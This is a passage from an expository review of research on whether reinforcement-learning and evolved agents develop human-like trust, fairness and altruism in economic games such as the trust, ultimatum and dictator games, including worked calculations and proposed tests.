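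The formula also fits people poorly. Zheng and colleagues cite human averages of about 50% sent and 37% returned. If the experimenter triples the money, a trustor who gets 37% back receives 1.11 for every 1 sent. A trustor who expected this and cared only about expected profit would therefore send everything, but people send half on average. Fear of losing money or doubts about the particular partner may explain some of the difference.

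### Human-like trust or a repeated bargain?

Yan (Diana) Wu, one of the paper's authors, says that "human-like trust" can emerge from pure trial and error, under conditions similar to those that let people develop trust (*Can Artificial Intelligence Agents Develop Trust With Humans?*, a 2024 press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher).

Nobody rewarded the agents for trusting or for being trustworthy, so whatever trust they showed came from their dealings with each other. People's trust depends on past experience and attitudes to the future too. Zheng and colleagues cite repeated trust games by Engle-Warnick and Slonim in which both affected people's strategies. Outside the laboratory, many of the people we trust are people we expect to deal with again, such as colleagues or a local shopkeeper. If "human-like trust" means the trust that grows in these relationships, the bargain the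 agents learned may be a reasonable model of it.

The human results that most need explaining come from strangers who play once, a situation that an agent trained with a fixed partner has not faced. The agent may return money strategically, having learned only that doing so keeps more money coming.

The dependence on memory and future rewards can't show whether the agents' trust is a bargain or a general habit, because both explanations predict it. A bargain needs memory and future rewards to work, and a general habit of trusting might need them to form, even if it later extended to people one will never see again. The low-γ result of Zheng and colleagues has the same limitation, since it shows that agents need future rewards to learn trust but not what a trained agent would do once those rewards were gone.

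Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to modelling trust between strangers in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*. In every round their program matched each of 240 trustors at random with one of 120 trustees, so a trustor met any particular trustee only about once in 120 rounds. Trust still became more common as the multiplier rose. However, the trustees' reward included a bonus for improving their reputation, so they weren't learning from money alone. Cheating also earned a trustee only about 21% more than honesty in the main comparisons, whereas in the example above it doubles the trustee's income for that round.

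Guo and colleagues also found that trust could decline as agents kept learning, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When they made the runs three times as long, trust kept falling in two of the three settings they examined and recovered late in the third. An experimenter who stopped early could therefore report a level of trust that would not last.

### What happens in the last round

Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, studied people and learning agents in five-round trust games. The two groups can therefore be compared in the last round, when a trustee has no later payment to protect. About 200 people each played 30 games against computer opponents that reciprocated both generosity and greed. Some people faced opponents they could profitably exploit, and others faced opponents against whom steady generosity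 earned the most. Duggins and colleagues then trained agents against the same opponents. Some agents were deep Q-networks, and others chose by recalling similar past situations.

The agents could see which round they were in, and most learned to keep nearly everything when they were trustees in the last round. People tended to do the same, although a substantial share of both people and agents did not. Those agents may just not have discovered yet that keeping nearly everything would earn them more.

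Duggins and colleagues also built a concern for others into some agents by adding the opponent's coins to their reward and subtracting a penalty for inequality. This made last-round defection (passing on less than a fifth of the available coins) 34 percentage points less common among the deep Q-networks and 22 points less common among the memory-based agents. People who said they had wanted a high score for both players defected 16 points less often than people who had cared only about their own score. The last round is therefore a useful test of whether an agent whose motives are unknown cares about others.

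The agents showed the same broad tendencies as people but learned differently and settled on different amounts. People needed about 15 games to develop a consistent strategy, while the agents needed 200 to 400. Many agents returned more than half of their coins as trustees, which people rarely did. The deep Q-networks earned high rewards but were among the poorest matches to the human data, and the agents with built-in concern for others did not match the prosocial people significantly better than selfish agents did. Duggins and colleagues had not tuned the agents to fit the human data, so a closer match may be possible.

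A version of the last-round test could show which of the two interpretations of the agents in Wu and colleagues' experiment is right. Researchers would train agents mostly in long games with a fixed partner, but occasionally in a single round with a stranger, and would let each agent see which kind of game it was in. They would then freeze copies of the trained trustees and have each one play a single round with a new stranger. If a frozen trustee couldn't see which kind of game it was in, it might return money only because it treated the stranger as its usual partner.

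A trustee that had learned to return money only as part of a bargain would keep everything in the single round. If it returned some, the researchers could let other copies of it keep learning in one-round games and compare them with agents that had only ever played such games. If the copies returned much more than the comparison agents at first, and then slowly returned less, that would be evidence of a learned preference. If the amount never fell, that would point to a mistake in the design, since each return costs the agent money.

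## Testing for fairness with the ultimatum game

A responder that refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game may be acting strategically, like a trustee that returns money, because the refusal can bring better offers later. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning agents play the game for millions of rounds. They concluded that agents become fair by maximising their own long-run reward, and that reputation, empathy and population structure aren't needed to explain it.

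### How the agents play

In each round, two agents divide one unit of money. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The responder, without seeing the offer, chooses one of the same three numbers as the smallest amount it will accept. If the offer is at least that large, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise both get nothing. The agents swap roles after every round.

Each agent has a table for each role. The nine rows of each table represent the nine possible combinations of offer and threshold in the previous round, so the agents remember only that round. All entries start at random values between 0 and 1.

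Suppose the last offer was 0.3 and the threshold was 0.5, so the deal failed. The new proposer looks up the row for that offer and threshold in its proposing table and finds that 0.5 has the highest entry, say 2. It offers 0.5, which meets the responder's threshold of 0.5, so each gets 0.5. If the best entry in the proposer's next row is 3, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the entry for offering 0.5 becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 3), or 2.12. The responder updates its own table in the same way.

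In each of the 100 runs per setting, Zheng and colleagues discarded the first 100 million rounds and averaged the next 1,000.

### What they settle on

When α was low and γ was high, nearly all offers and thresholds ended at one half. Other settings gave different results:

- With both at 0.1, the agents learned from experience but gave little weight to the future, and only low offers with low thresholds survived.
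- With both at 0.9, new results kept overwriting old ones, and the agents moved between several splits without a stable pattern.
- With α at 0.9 and γ at 0.1, responders accepted almost anything and proposers chose nearly at random.

Zheng and colleagues then fixed α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9 and varied the low offer. Almost all play was fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% was fair at 0.25, and about half at 0.45. The size of the generous offer hardly mattered, because agents rarely made or demanded it. Most pairs settled on one split and stayed with it, so 80% fair play means roughly four pairs in five divided the money equally.

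Zheng and colleagues compare these results with human behaviour and report that responders would reject offers below 20% with a probability of 80%. They base that figure on the share of responders whose threshold was one half, not on actual refusals. By then the agents were accepting nearly every offer, whereas people still rejected about 16% of offers in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. The agents therefore match people's offers more closely than their rejections, which are the stronger evidence of a taste for fairness.

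### How a pair reaches the equal split

In the main example, where the low offer was 0.3, the agents took about 60,000 rounds to learn to make deals. Responders stopped demanding 0.8 because it usually left them with nothing, and proposers stopped offering 0.8 because smaller offers also succeeded and left them with more. Low offers to responders who demanded half disappeared too, since those deals always failed. Three combinations remained: an offer of half to a responder who demanded half, a low offer to a responder who accepted it, and an offer of half to a responder who would have accepted less.

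The even split doesn't last. A responder that is offered 0.5 earns the same whether its acceptance threshold is 0.3 or 0.5, so learning doesn't raise a threshold that has fallen. The proposer eventually tries offering 0.3, finds that the responder still accepts, and keeps the extra money.

Once a pair has settled into low offers, the responder may hold out for half. Either the proposer then gives in, or the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. In runs where the agents explored more often, the pair split equally more than 70% of the time in the round after a responder demanded half and got a low offer. Random exploration rarely changed the outcome once the agents' preferences had formed.

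### What a refusal is worth

The bargaining is easiest to analyse when one agent always proposes and the other always responds. Zheng and colleagues also ran this version and found very similar results. With a γ of 0.9, the earlier example put the value of accepting 0.3 forever at 3.0 and the value of one successful refusal at 4.5. If the responder has to refuse n times before it receives 0.5 in every round, its income is worth:

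0.9ⁿ × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 × 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 4.05 after two refusals, 3.65 after three and 3.28 after four. After five it is 2.95, which is less than the responder would have earned by accepting. The responder therefore earns more by holding out if the proposer gives in within four rounds.

For other values, refusing n times is worthwhile when γⁿ is greater than the low offer divided by 0.5. Zheng and colleagues found that equal and low splits were about equally common at an α of 0.12 and a γ of 0.6. That γ is the break-even value for one refusal in the earlier example, although the agents in their simulation swapped roles and explored more.

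The proposer can hold out as well. If it keeps offering 0.3 and the responder eventually gives in, the proposer earns 0.7 per round instead of 0.5. By the same reasoning, that gain justifies at most three failed rounds, one fewer than for the responder. The table repeats the calculation for the three low offers for which Zheng and colleagues report the share of fair play.

| Low offer | Failed rounds the responder can afford | Failed rounds the proposer can afford | Fair play in the simulations |
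|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | 5 | nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 1 (breaks even) | 0 | about half |

As the low offer rises, the responder's advantage shrinks and fair play becomes less common. The agents don't calculate this advantage, and a responder that has never won a standoff has had no chance to learn that one would benefit it. But the comparison suggests that responders demand half because of what they can gain by it.

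This can't be the whole explanation, because a responder offered 0.45 gains nothing by holding out, yet about half of the play was still fair. Some pairs probably reached an equal split by chance early on and stayed there because it gave both of them a reward in every round.

Researchers have few other results to check this against. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) notes that theorists have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma to study repeated play.

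### When the players take turns

The calculation changes when the agents swap roles, as they did in the main experiment. If both offer 0.3 when they propose and accept 0.3 when they respond, each gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next, an average of 0.5. Any other split that both agents use, whether it is equal or based on an offer of 0.1, also gives each of them an average of 0.5 in the long run.

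The order of rewards makes a small difference. With a γ of 0.9, an agent about to respond to a low offer can expect 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 again, and so on, for a discounted total of about 4.89. Equal splits from now on would total 5, but only 4.5 if the agent has to refuse once to get them, so it does better by accepting the low offer.

Refusing can still benefit the agent if its partner starts offering half while the agent itself continues to offer 0.3, which would be worth about 5.45. However, the partner can refuse low offers for the same reason, and once both agents offer half, neither is better off than when both made low offers.

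The agents probably become fair anyway because each has a separate table for each role. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues value a proposer's income from low offers at 0.7 / (1 − γ), or 7 when γ is 0.9, as if the agent proposed in every round. If the simulations also update each table as if the agent never changed roles, the agent learns to demand half when it responds without taking into account what it earns from low offers when it proposes.

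Zheng and colleagues explain fairness by saying that responders take a loss now to earn a larger total later. This is true of an agent's whole income only when roles are fixed. If the agents alternate roles, both average half whichever split they use, so the explanation applies only to what they earn as responders. Zheng and colleagues also tried assigning roles at random in each round, which has the same problem. The fixed-role version is therefore the best support for their explanation.

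### Is self-interest enough?

Zheng and colleagues call an agent's pursuit of its own reward "endogenous", meaning internal, and contrast it with outside influences such as reputation. But their agents' behavior also depends on their situation. Each agent meets the same partner every time and can see what that partner did in the last round, so it remembers being refused, which is already a simple form of reputation.

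A later experiment from the same research group shows how much this information matters. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) kept the internal settings that had produced fairness (α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9) but let the proposer see only its own previous offer. When both agents learned from money alone, fairness disappeared and they settled on low offers.

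Human proposers know more than this, because they can see whether the responder accepted. But they know less than the agents in *Decoding fairness*, which can see the responder's threshold even after a successful deal. A person whose offer of 0.5 was accepted can't tell that 0.3 would have been enough. The obvious next experiment is to let the proposer remember its offer and whether the responder accepted it.

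Many human experiments are also anonymous and last one round. With γ near 0, to represent a game without a future, the model predicts that a responder will accept 20% of the pot, so it fails to explain why people often reject such low offers in these experiments, the result that made the ultimatum game famous.

One reply is that people bring the habit of refusing low offers from everyday life, as they may bring the habit of giving. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) made this argument in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, long before the recent simulations. They point out that real bargaining is rarely anonymous, so refusing can build a reputation for toughness, and that a shopper who rejects a price may expect to find a better one elsewhere. A laboratory game can trigger these habits even though the reasons for them are missing.

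This is plausible, but *Decoding fairness* doesn't test it. In one robustness check, 50 agents stood in a ring and each played with its two neighbours. Eventually, more than 80% of their choices were fair. But each agent had separate tables for each neighbour, as in the similar trust experiment, so nothing it learned from one could affect how it treated the other. The ring was essentially 50 separate bargains, so it can't show how an agent would treat a stranger.

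Another weakness is that the agents' options include an exact half. A responder can demand more than 0.3 only by choosing 0.5 or 0.8, and demands for 0.8 fail early on. Agents that could also choose 0.4 might settle there. Zheng and colleagues varied the low and generous offers but always kept the middle one at 0.5, so their checks don't rule this out. When they moved the other offers closer to half, to 0.4 and 0.6, fairness required a lower α and a higher γ.

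In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a model in which agents on a two-dimensional grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds instead of choosing them from a fixed menu. The experimenters control the size of each adjustment. Fairness was higher than among agents that imitated successful neighbours, and it was again generally highest when agents valued both past experience and future rewards. This makes it less likely that the menu alone produced the original result.

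The review repeats the claim that outside factors aren't needed, but it also concedes that other learning models may reproduce the same behaviour and that researchers haven't yet tested these models directly on people. Both concessions matter here because two models from 1995 explain generous offers in quite different ways.

### Slow learning as a rival explanation

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used a rule with no discount factor. Their simulated players only become more likely to repeat choices that have earned them something. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for every possible choice, and picks a choice with a probability equal to that choice's share of the player's total propensity. If a choice earns x, the player adds x to that choice's propensity.

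In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10, and the responder sets the largest demand it will accept. Suppose each player starts with equal propensities that add up to 10, so every choice has a probability of about 11%. If the proposer demands 8 and the responder accepts demands of up to 8, the proposer earns 8 and becomes 51% likely to repeat its demand, while the responder earns 2 and becomes only 26% likely to repeat its choice.

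Responders therefore learn slowly to accept small amounts, while proposers learn quickly which demands succeed. If proposers soon stop making very low offers, responders rarely get the chance to learn that accepting one earns more than refusing it. Low offers can then stay unprofitable for proposers for a long time, even though no responder is refusing them in order to earn more later.

In simulations that started from random propensities, play stayed far from the selfish prediction. Roth and Erev extended some ultimatum simulations to a million rounds to examine the very long run, and only then did one version of the model, with occasional experiments and gradual forgetting, begin to approach that prediction.

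Roth and Erev also compared the model with people from four countries who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was 500 tokens out of 1,000. By the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia but had risen to 600 in Israel, while in Japan demands clustered at 550 and 600. When they started their simulations from people's initial demands, the simulated groups diverged in much the same way. However, those starting points already reflected human fairness, so this comparison can't explain where it came from.

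The model also predicted when people would stop sharing. In a market game where several buyers (usually nine) competed for one seller's object, the simulated players quickly learned to offer nearly its full value, as people did. In another game, either player could pay for a good that benefited both. People learned to let the second player pay, which left the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. The model moved towards this outcome too, though more slowly for the second player. The same learning rule accounted for fairly generous offers in one game and very unequal results in two others. This is a harder test than *Decoding fairness* attempted.

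Gale and colleagues studied learning in large populations of proposers and responders who divide 40 units. In their equations, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Starting from an equal mix of strategies, the proposers settled on offering 9 units, a little over 20% of the total.

They then added noise by having a small fraction of players mistakenly learn a strategy suited to some other game. Offers often stayed at 9 when responders made such mistakes ten times as often as proposers, but fell to 1 when proposers made them much more often than responders. A responder who would refuse very low offers loses little when one is made, and nothing if proposers have stopped making them, so learning does little to remove the habit of refusing, and noise can sustain it.

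Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to make more mistakes when offers are low, because they have little at stake. When they built this into the model and started from an equal mix, offers stayed at 9 for every noise setting they report. They warn against relying on the exact figure, since other assumptions about mistakes can raise or lower it. But even when up to 95% of the mistaken players used an equal split, offers hardly changed.

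With 40 possible offers and no fixed partner, the simulated offers were closer to a fifth than a half, which weakens the claim that learning from reward naturally leads to equal division. Gale and colleagues attribute the larger human offers to habits from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly balanced. Like the agents' low offers in *Decoding fairness*, these results depend on how long the learning lasts. In some settings the simulated populations soon reached offers of about 20% but later fell to the smallest possible offer.

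A simpler calculation shows why responders accept low offers when future rewards don't count. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, a 2020 paper, a proposer chooses between splitting $10 equally and keeping $8. If there is any chance of an unequal offer, a responder that adjusts its behaviour towards higher reward always moves towards accepting the $2, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer gains from offering the equal split only while the responder accepts the unequal one less than five-eighths of the time, since trying to keep $8 then brings in less than $5 on average. But as the proposer makes fewer unequal offers, the responder has less to gain by accepting them and changes more slowly.

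The two explanations make different predictions. If responders refuse low offers as a bargaining tactic, they should accept more of them when partners change every round. If refusals persist because responders have little reason to stop, changing partners should matter less and raising the stakes should matter more. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when the pot was larger, although responders who care about fairness might also accept a low offer if refusing it meant losing enough money.

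### Adding fairness to the reward

Zhang and colleagues built their 2026 model mainly to see what happens when agents pursue fairness as well as money. Each agent has a second table that records a bonus for equal payoffs, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much this table counts when the agent chooses. About 85% of choices were fair without the bonus, and nearly all offers were equal when fairness had enough weight.

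These agents, like the ones with inequity aversion written into their reward, can't show how a concern for fairness arises, but they do show that a responder's threshold is an unreliable measure of that concern. When fairness had a moderate weight, most responders lowered their thresholds to 0.3, even though proposers now offered half almost every time. Responders still earned money by accepting an occasional low offer, and the proposers' own concern for fairness kept them from exploiting the lower thresholds. At a higher weight, most responders went back to demanding half.

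At the highest weight, responders became about equally likely to choose any threshold, including 0.8. Under the reward formula, a failed deal counts as fair because both agents get nothing. Someone who looked only at the thresholds could think these agents were demanding generous offers, when they were indifferent between equal outcomes.

In another version, only responders received the fairness bonus, and proposers saw just their own last offer. Proposers still learned to offer half if the bonus was large enough. Fair offers can therefore come from proposers whose only reward is money.

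### Deep networks

All of these agents and simulated players choose from a short list of options. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using deep reinforcement learning to handle offers of any size. Few researchers seem to have done this for the ultimatum game with networks that start from random weights, so the evidence for learned fairness comes almost entirely from simpler models.

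The nearest deep-learning example is *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 study in which neural networks played related games where bargaining could continue after an offer was turned down. The networks began with low offers and moved towards more even ones over time. But a player in these games may refuse an offer simply because it expects a better one later, while a responder who refuses in the ultimatum game gets nothing from that round.

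Deep networks generalise, so one trained with many partners and offers could treat a stranger much as it had learned to treat similar partners. Researchers could adapt the single-round test proposed for trustees to see whether the network still refused low offers.

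## Testing for altruism with costly giving

Altruism is harder to produce through reward learning than trust or fairness. A trustee that returns money may receive more later, and a responder that refuses a low offer may get a better one in a later round. But a dictator that gives money away gets nothing back, even when the game is repeated.

Suppose a Q-learning agent is the dictator in every round and can keep the whole pot of 1 or give half of it away. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, keeping everything in every round is worth 10, while giving half once and keeping everything afterwards is worth 9.5. The difference equals the size of the gift for every value of γ, because the gift doesn't affect later rounds. The agent therefore learns to keep everything. If it explores at random 1% of the time, it will still give in about one round in 200, so that is the baseline for comparing rates of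 giving.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) trained deep reinforcement learning agents in a game much like this one, modeling its game on food-sharing experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, has a supply of food. At each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that can't act. Eating keeps the possessor's energy high, while passing leaves a 10% chance that its energy will drop. In 20 training runs, possessors rewarded only for their own energy rarely passed food, and being able to see that the partner was hungry made no difference. These possessors had a γ of 0.99, so they gave future rewards a lot of weight.

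An episode ended if either agent went hungry for ten steps in a row. This rule gave a well-fed possessor no selfish reason to feed its partner, because the possessor's reward came from changes in its own hunger and it lost nothing when the episode ended.

Lasting giving must therefore have another cause. Researchers have tried to produce it with habits learned in other games, natural selection, training with shared rewards, rewards from a third party, and a link between one agent's bodily state and another's.

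### Selfish agents in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Most of this research starts from the earlier finding that self-interested learning agents usually end up defecting in these situations, even when cooperation would benefit each of them in the long run.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) measured this in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games described earlier. Groups of five selfish agents earned a total reward of about 0 in Cleanup, because nobody cleaned the river, and about 400 in Harvest, the amount a group collects when everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

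Selfish agents fail even when the consequences come quickly, so delay is only part of the problem. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner lost 2. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Against a partner that answers one defection by defecting forever, steady cooperation would earn 20 on average and defection only 4.

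The selfish agents still learned to defect all the time. An untrained partner acts at random and doesn't retaliate, so defecting earns 2 more than cooperating in every round. Both agents can learn this before either learns to punish defection. The table-based agents in the trust game recovered from a similar collapse, so the failure isn't universal. Even if the selfish agents had learned to cooperate, it wouldn't be altruism, because cooperating this way earns both agents more.

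### Habits carried over from other games

*Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* (Spiliopoulos, 2015) tested whether neural networks carry habits from one game to another, as people may carry everyday generosity into laboratory experiments.

The networks began with random weights and played games with two players and two actions each. A network received all eight payoffs, four for itself and four for its opponent, and chose an action. After each game, the learning algorithm made the network more likely to choose the action that would have earned it the most against the opponent's actual choice. This is easier than reinforcement learning, because the network gets the right answer after every game instead of having to find it by trial and error.

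Spiliopoulos trained populations of ten networks on 70,000 games each, with a new random opponent every time. Most populations saw only one type of game. He then stopped the learning and gave the networks 1,000 games of each type.

When networks trained on the prisoner's dilemma played new prisoner's dilemmas, both players defected in 99.8% of games. The figure was only 0.8% for networks trained on games without conflict, where the same outcome is best for both players. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma always lowers a player's own payoff, and these networks could not recover the loss later because they were frozen and had no further games with the same opponents.

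Spiliopoulos suggests that these networks had learned a simple rule, such as choosing the outcome best for the two players together. In games without conflict, that rule always leads to the highest payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, it resembles concern for the other player.

However, the networks may not have detected the change of game. Spiliopoulos altered the payoffs in small steps, turning a prisoner's dilemma into other games and back again. For most types of game, networks trained on that type alone hardly changed their choices as the incentives changed. Networks trained on all seven types did adjust, and both players defected in 90% of prisoner's dilemmas. The habit of cooperating seems to persist only in networks that haven't learned when it lowers their own payoff.

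Spiliopoulos tested only the networks' first reactions to the new games and suggests letting them continue to learn. Their cooperation would probably fade if they did. In the original training, most populations stabilized within 10,000 to 20,000 games.

Several experiments that Spiliopoulos reviews found a similar effect in people, who cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma after playing games that reward coordination. This supports the idea that people bring habits into the laboratory, but it doesn't show that those habits explain why they give to strangers. The same networks could play a dictator game, which fits their format if the opponent's action has no effect on the payoffs.

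### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection can favour giving that never benefits the giver. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a helpful behaviour spreads when:

r · b > c

Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipients gain, and r is the genetic relatedness between the helper and the recipients. Both c and b are measured in fitness, meaning success in leaving copies of one's genes. An individual that helps its relatives may leave fewer descendants, but the relatives carry many of the same genes and leave more.

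Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested Hamilton's rule with simulated robots. Each group of eight robots searched an arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. For each item, a robot could keep the reward or give it up, in which case the other seven divided a different reward. A small neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes, initially random, set the strengths of its connections. Robots that gained more fitness were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mixing and mutation.

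Suppose a robot loses 1 by sharing an item, and the other seven gain a total of 4. Waibel and colleagues set the relatedness within a group by cloning robots. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, each clone has six copies of itself among its seven companions, while the outsider has none. The average relatedness is therefore (7 × 6) / (8 × 7), or 0.75. Relatedness times benefit (r · b) is then 3, which is more than the loss of 1, so sharing should spread. If the robots are unrelated, r · b is 0 and sharing should disappear. At a relatedness of 0.25, r · b equals the loss, and selection should favour neither keeping nor sharing.

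Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations in each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but individual populations drifted to very different levels of sharing.

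These robots meet the definition of altruism. A robot that shared an item lost the reward, and the others couldn't reciprocate because their networks had no memory. But the robots didn't learn during their lives, because their genes completely determined their networks. The experimenters also gave the robots the option to share and decided how closely related those in each group were.

### Help for relatives but not for strangers

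In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) found the same pattern when helping was a more complicated action. Their simulated robots searched for food in pairs and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner stayed beside it, but the partner then had less time to find food.

After 500 generations, robots that evolved with clones as partners helped about four times as often as they would have by chance. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance, because they had evolved to avoid stuck robots rather than risk colliding with them.

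André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. Even after 2,000 generations, the robots hadn't evolved to return help. They were capable of it, because André and Nolfi could breed robots that helped only helpful partners, and these robots survived when added to selfish populations. But at least 15 mutations separated a selfish robot from an efficient reciprocator, and robots with only some of them did badly, in some cases because they focused so much on their partner that they didn't eat.

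These evolving robots readily gave to relatives but didn't develop reciprocity at all. By contrast, agents that learn during their lives can discover reciprocity, as in the trust game, but learn not to give in a dictator game. Researchers explaining human giving therefore have to specify whether learning or selection produced it, because the two tend to produce different kinds of help.

The robots that help their clones resemble Q-learning players that cooperate while sharing a Q-table, since both interact with copies of themselves. Training all agents with the same weights in effect sets their relatedness to 1.

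Relatives can also come to help each other in a less controlled setting. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents that evolved continuously in a simulated environment came to feed their kin at a cost to themselves. The designers gave them only the ability to tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart. Two papers from 2025 instead build in the concern for others. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* adds the rewards of genetically similar agents to each agent's own, and *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* writes the rule into the agents' decisions.

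### Evolving the reward itself

Evolution might also shape what an agent finds rewarding and leave the agent to learn how to get it. Wang and colleagues tried this in Cleanup and Harvest. Their work bears on whether a social preference could evolve if nobody programmed it in, which the earlier inequity-aversion experiments left open.

Each agent had two neural networks. One chose its actions and learned during play. The other, a very small reward network, took in the recent rewards of all five players and produced an extra reward, which the agent added to its reward for eating apples. The reward network's weights changed only through mutation and selection over many games, not through learning.

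When each agent had its own reward network and played with random partners, evolution didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent whose reward network made it clean the river made apples grow for everyone, including agents that never cleaned, so selection favoured selfish networks.

Two changes led to cooperation. In the first, a program ranked the agents by how cooperatively they had behaved and grouped similar ones together. This worked only when the agents also had reward networks. In the second, all five players in a game received the same reward network, and selection favoured reward networks whose groups collected the most in total. Players were matched at random, but these groups did about as well as groups of agents with hand-written inequity aversion.

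In Cleanup, the evolved network apparently rewarded agents when others got apples, a simple form of concern for others. Harvest seemed to need something more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop each other from taking too much.

The design strongly favoured these preferences, though nobody wrote them in by hand. Wang and colleagues selected the shared networks by how well the whole group did, and they let every agent see everyone's rewards. All five players in a game also had the same shared network, so a selfish network couldn't exploit a generous one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that group-level selection followed by learning is enough to produce these preferences, but not the claim that learning alone is enough.

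It's also unclear whether the agents were altruistic. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* distinguishes cooperation, which increases the fitness of both helper and recipient, from altruism, which lowers the helper's fitness. An agent that cleans the river may eat enough of the resulting apples to gain more than it loses by cleaning. A dictator game with copies of the agents that no longer learn could settle this, though the experimenter would have to account for the evolved reward network when interpreting the gifts.

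### Not knowing whose reward one shares

Baker took a different approach to the failure of selfish agents. During training, he varied how much the agents shared their rewards between episodes and gave them unreliable information about the amount. He then tested them without any sharing and told them there was none.

In his prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent's reward is (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 4 − 6w for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 6w − 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In both cases, cooperating earns the agent a higher reward when w is above one third.

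Baker's agents saw only a noisy estimate of w, and one agent's estimate could be much better than the other's. An agent that knew w exactly could ignore its partner's behaviour, but for these agents a partner's cooperation is a clue that the two share rewards. It therefore makes sense to cooperate with partners who cooperate and defect against those who defect.

The agents kept reciprocating in the ordinary game, where each earned only its own payoff. They mostly cooperated with each other but defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When Baker gave both agents the same noisy information during training, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting.

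In a version with three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a program it had watched but never played. The agent defected much more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Unlike selfish agents and those trained without uncertainty, these agents had learned to use reputation.

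The agents could see how many rounds had passed but not when the game would end, so even cooperation with a new partner in the last round isn't altruism here. As far as a cooperating agent knew, the others might see its choice and respond in the next round.

Baker's agents also formed teams. In one game, five agents each chose a partner, and two agents that chose each other earned 2 each. An agent whose choice wasn't returned lost 2, while the agent it had chosen gained 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, but Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted.

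In a more complicated game, three agents competed for food that could support only two. After training with uncertain sharing, the same agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had cooperated to keep it away from the food.

These agents had no human data, but they don't count as from-scratch agents in the sense used here, because Baker often rewarded them for their partners' success during training. Afterwards they still reciprocated, which benefited them in the repeated games where he tested them. Since they had learned to use information about shared rewards, they would probably keep everything in a dictator game if they knew they had no share in the recipient's reward, but they might still give if they were unsure.

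### A predator that pays for generosity

In *Fishing Free-Riders using Altruism*, Hong, Gu and colleagues describe giving that emerges because a third party rewards it. Their model has a predator and two prey. One prey, the "altruist", stays in one place and can give benefits to the other, the "recipient", only when the recipient comes to it. The predator decides where to hunt and how much to reward the altruist for giving.

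Each of the two prey repeatedly adjusted its behaviour to increase its own fitness. A neural network planned the predator's actions 4 to 512 steps at a time. When the plans covered 16 steps or fewer, the altruist gave almost nothing. With longer plans, the predator began to reward gifts, and giving rose to about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gifts attracted the recipient, which made both prey easier to catch.

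The altruist's fitness rose from −1 to about −0.69, while the recipient's fell from 0 to about −0.32 despite the gifts. Hong and colleagues call this altruism, but it fails the definition used here because the predator repays the giver, and it is closer to baiting a trap. When the predator committed to a single plan for all 512 steps, it kept paying at about the same rate, and the altruist cut its giving to less than half of the peak, as one would expect from an agent that gives in order to be paid.

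### Feeling another agent's hunger

Yoshida and Man also tested agents whose own bodily state depended partly on their partner's. They describe this as a form of empathy. The possessor's reward comes from keeping its hunger, D, as low as possible, and the coupled version is:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

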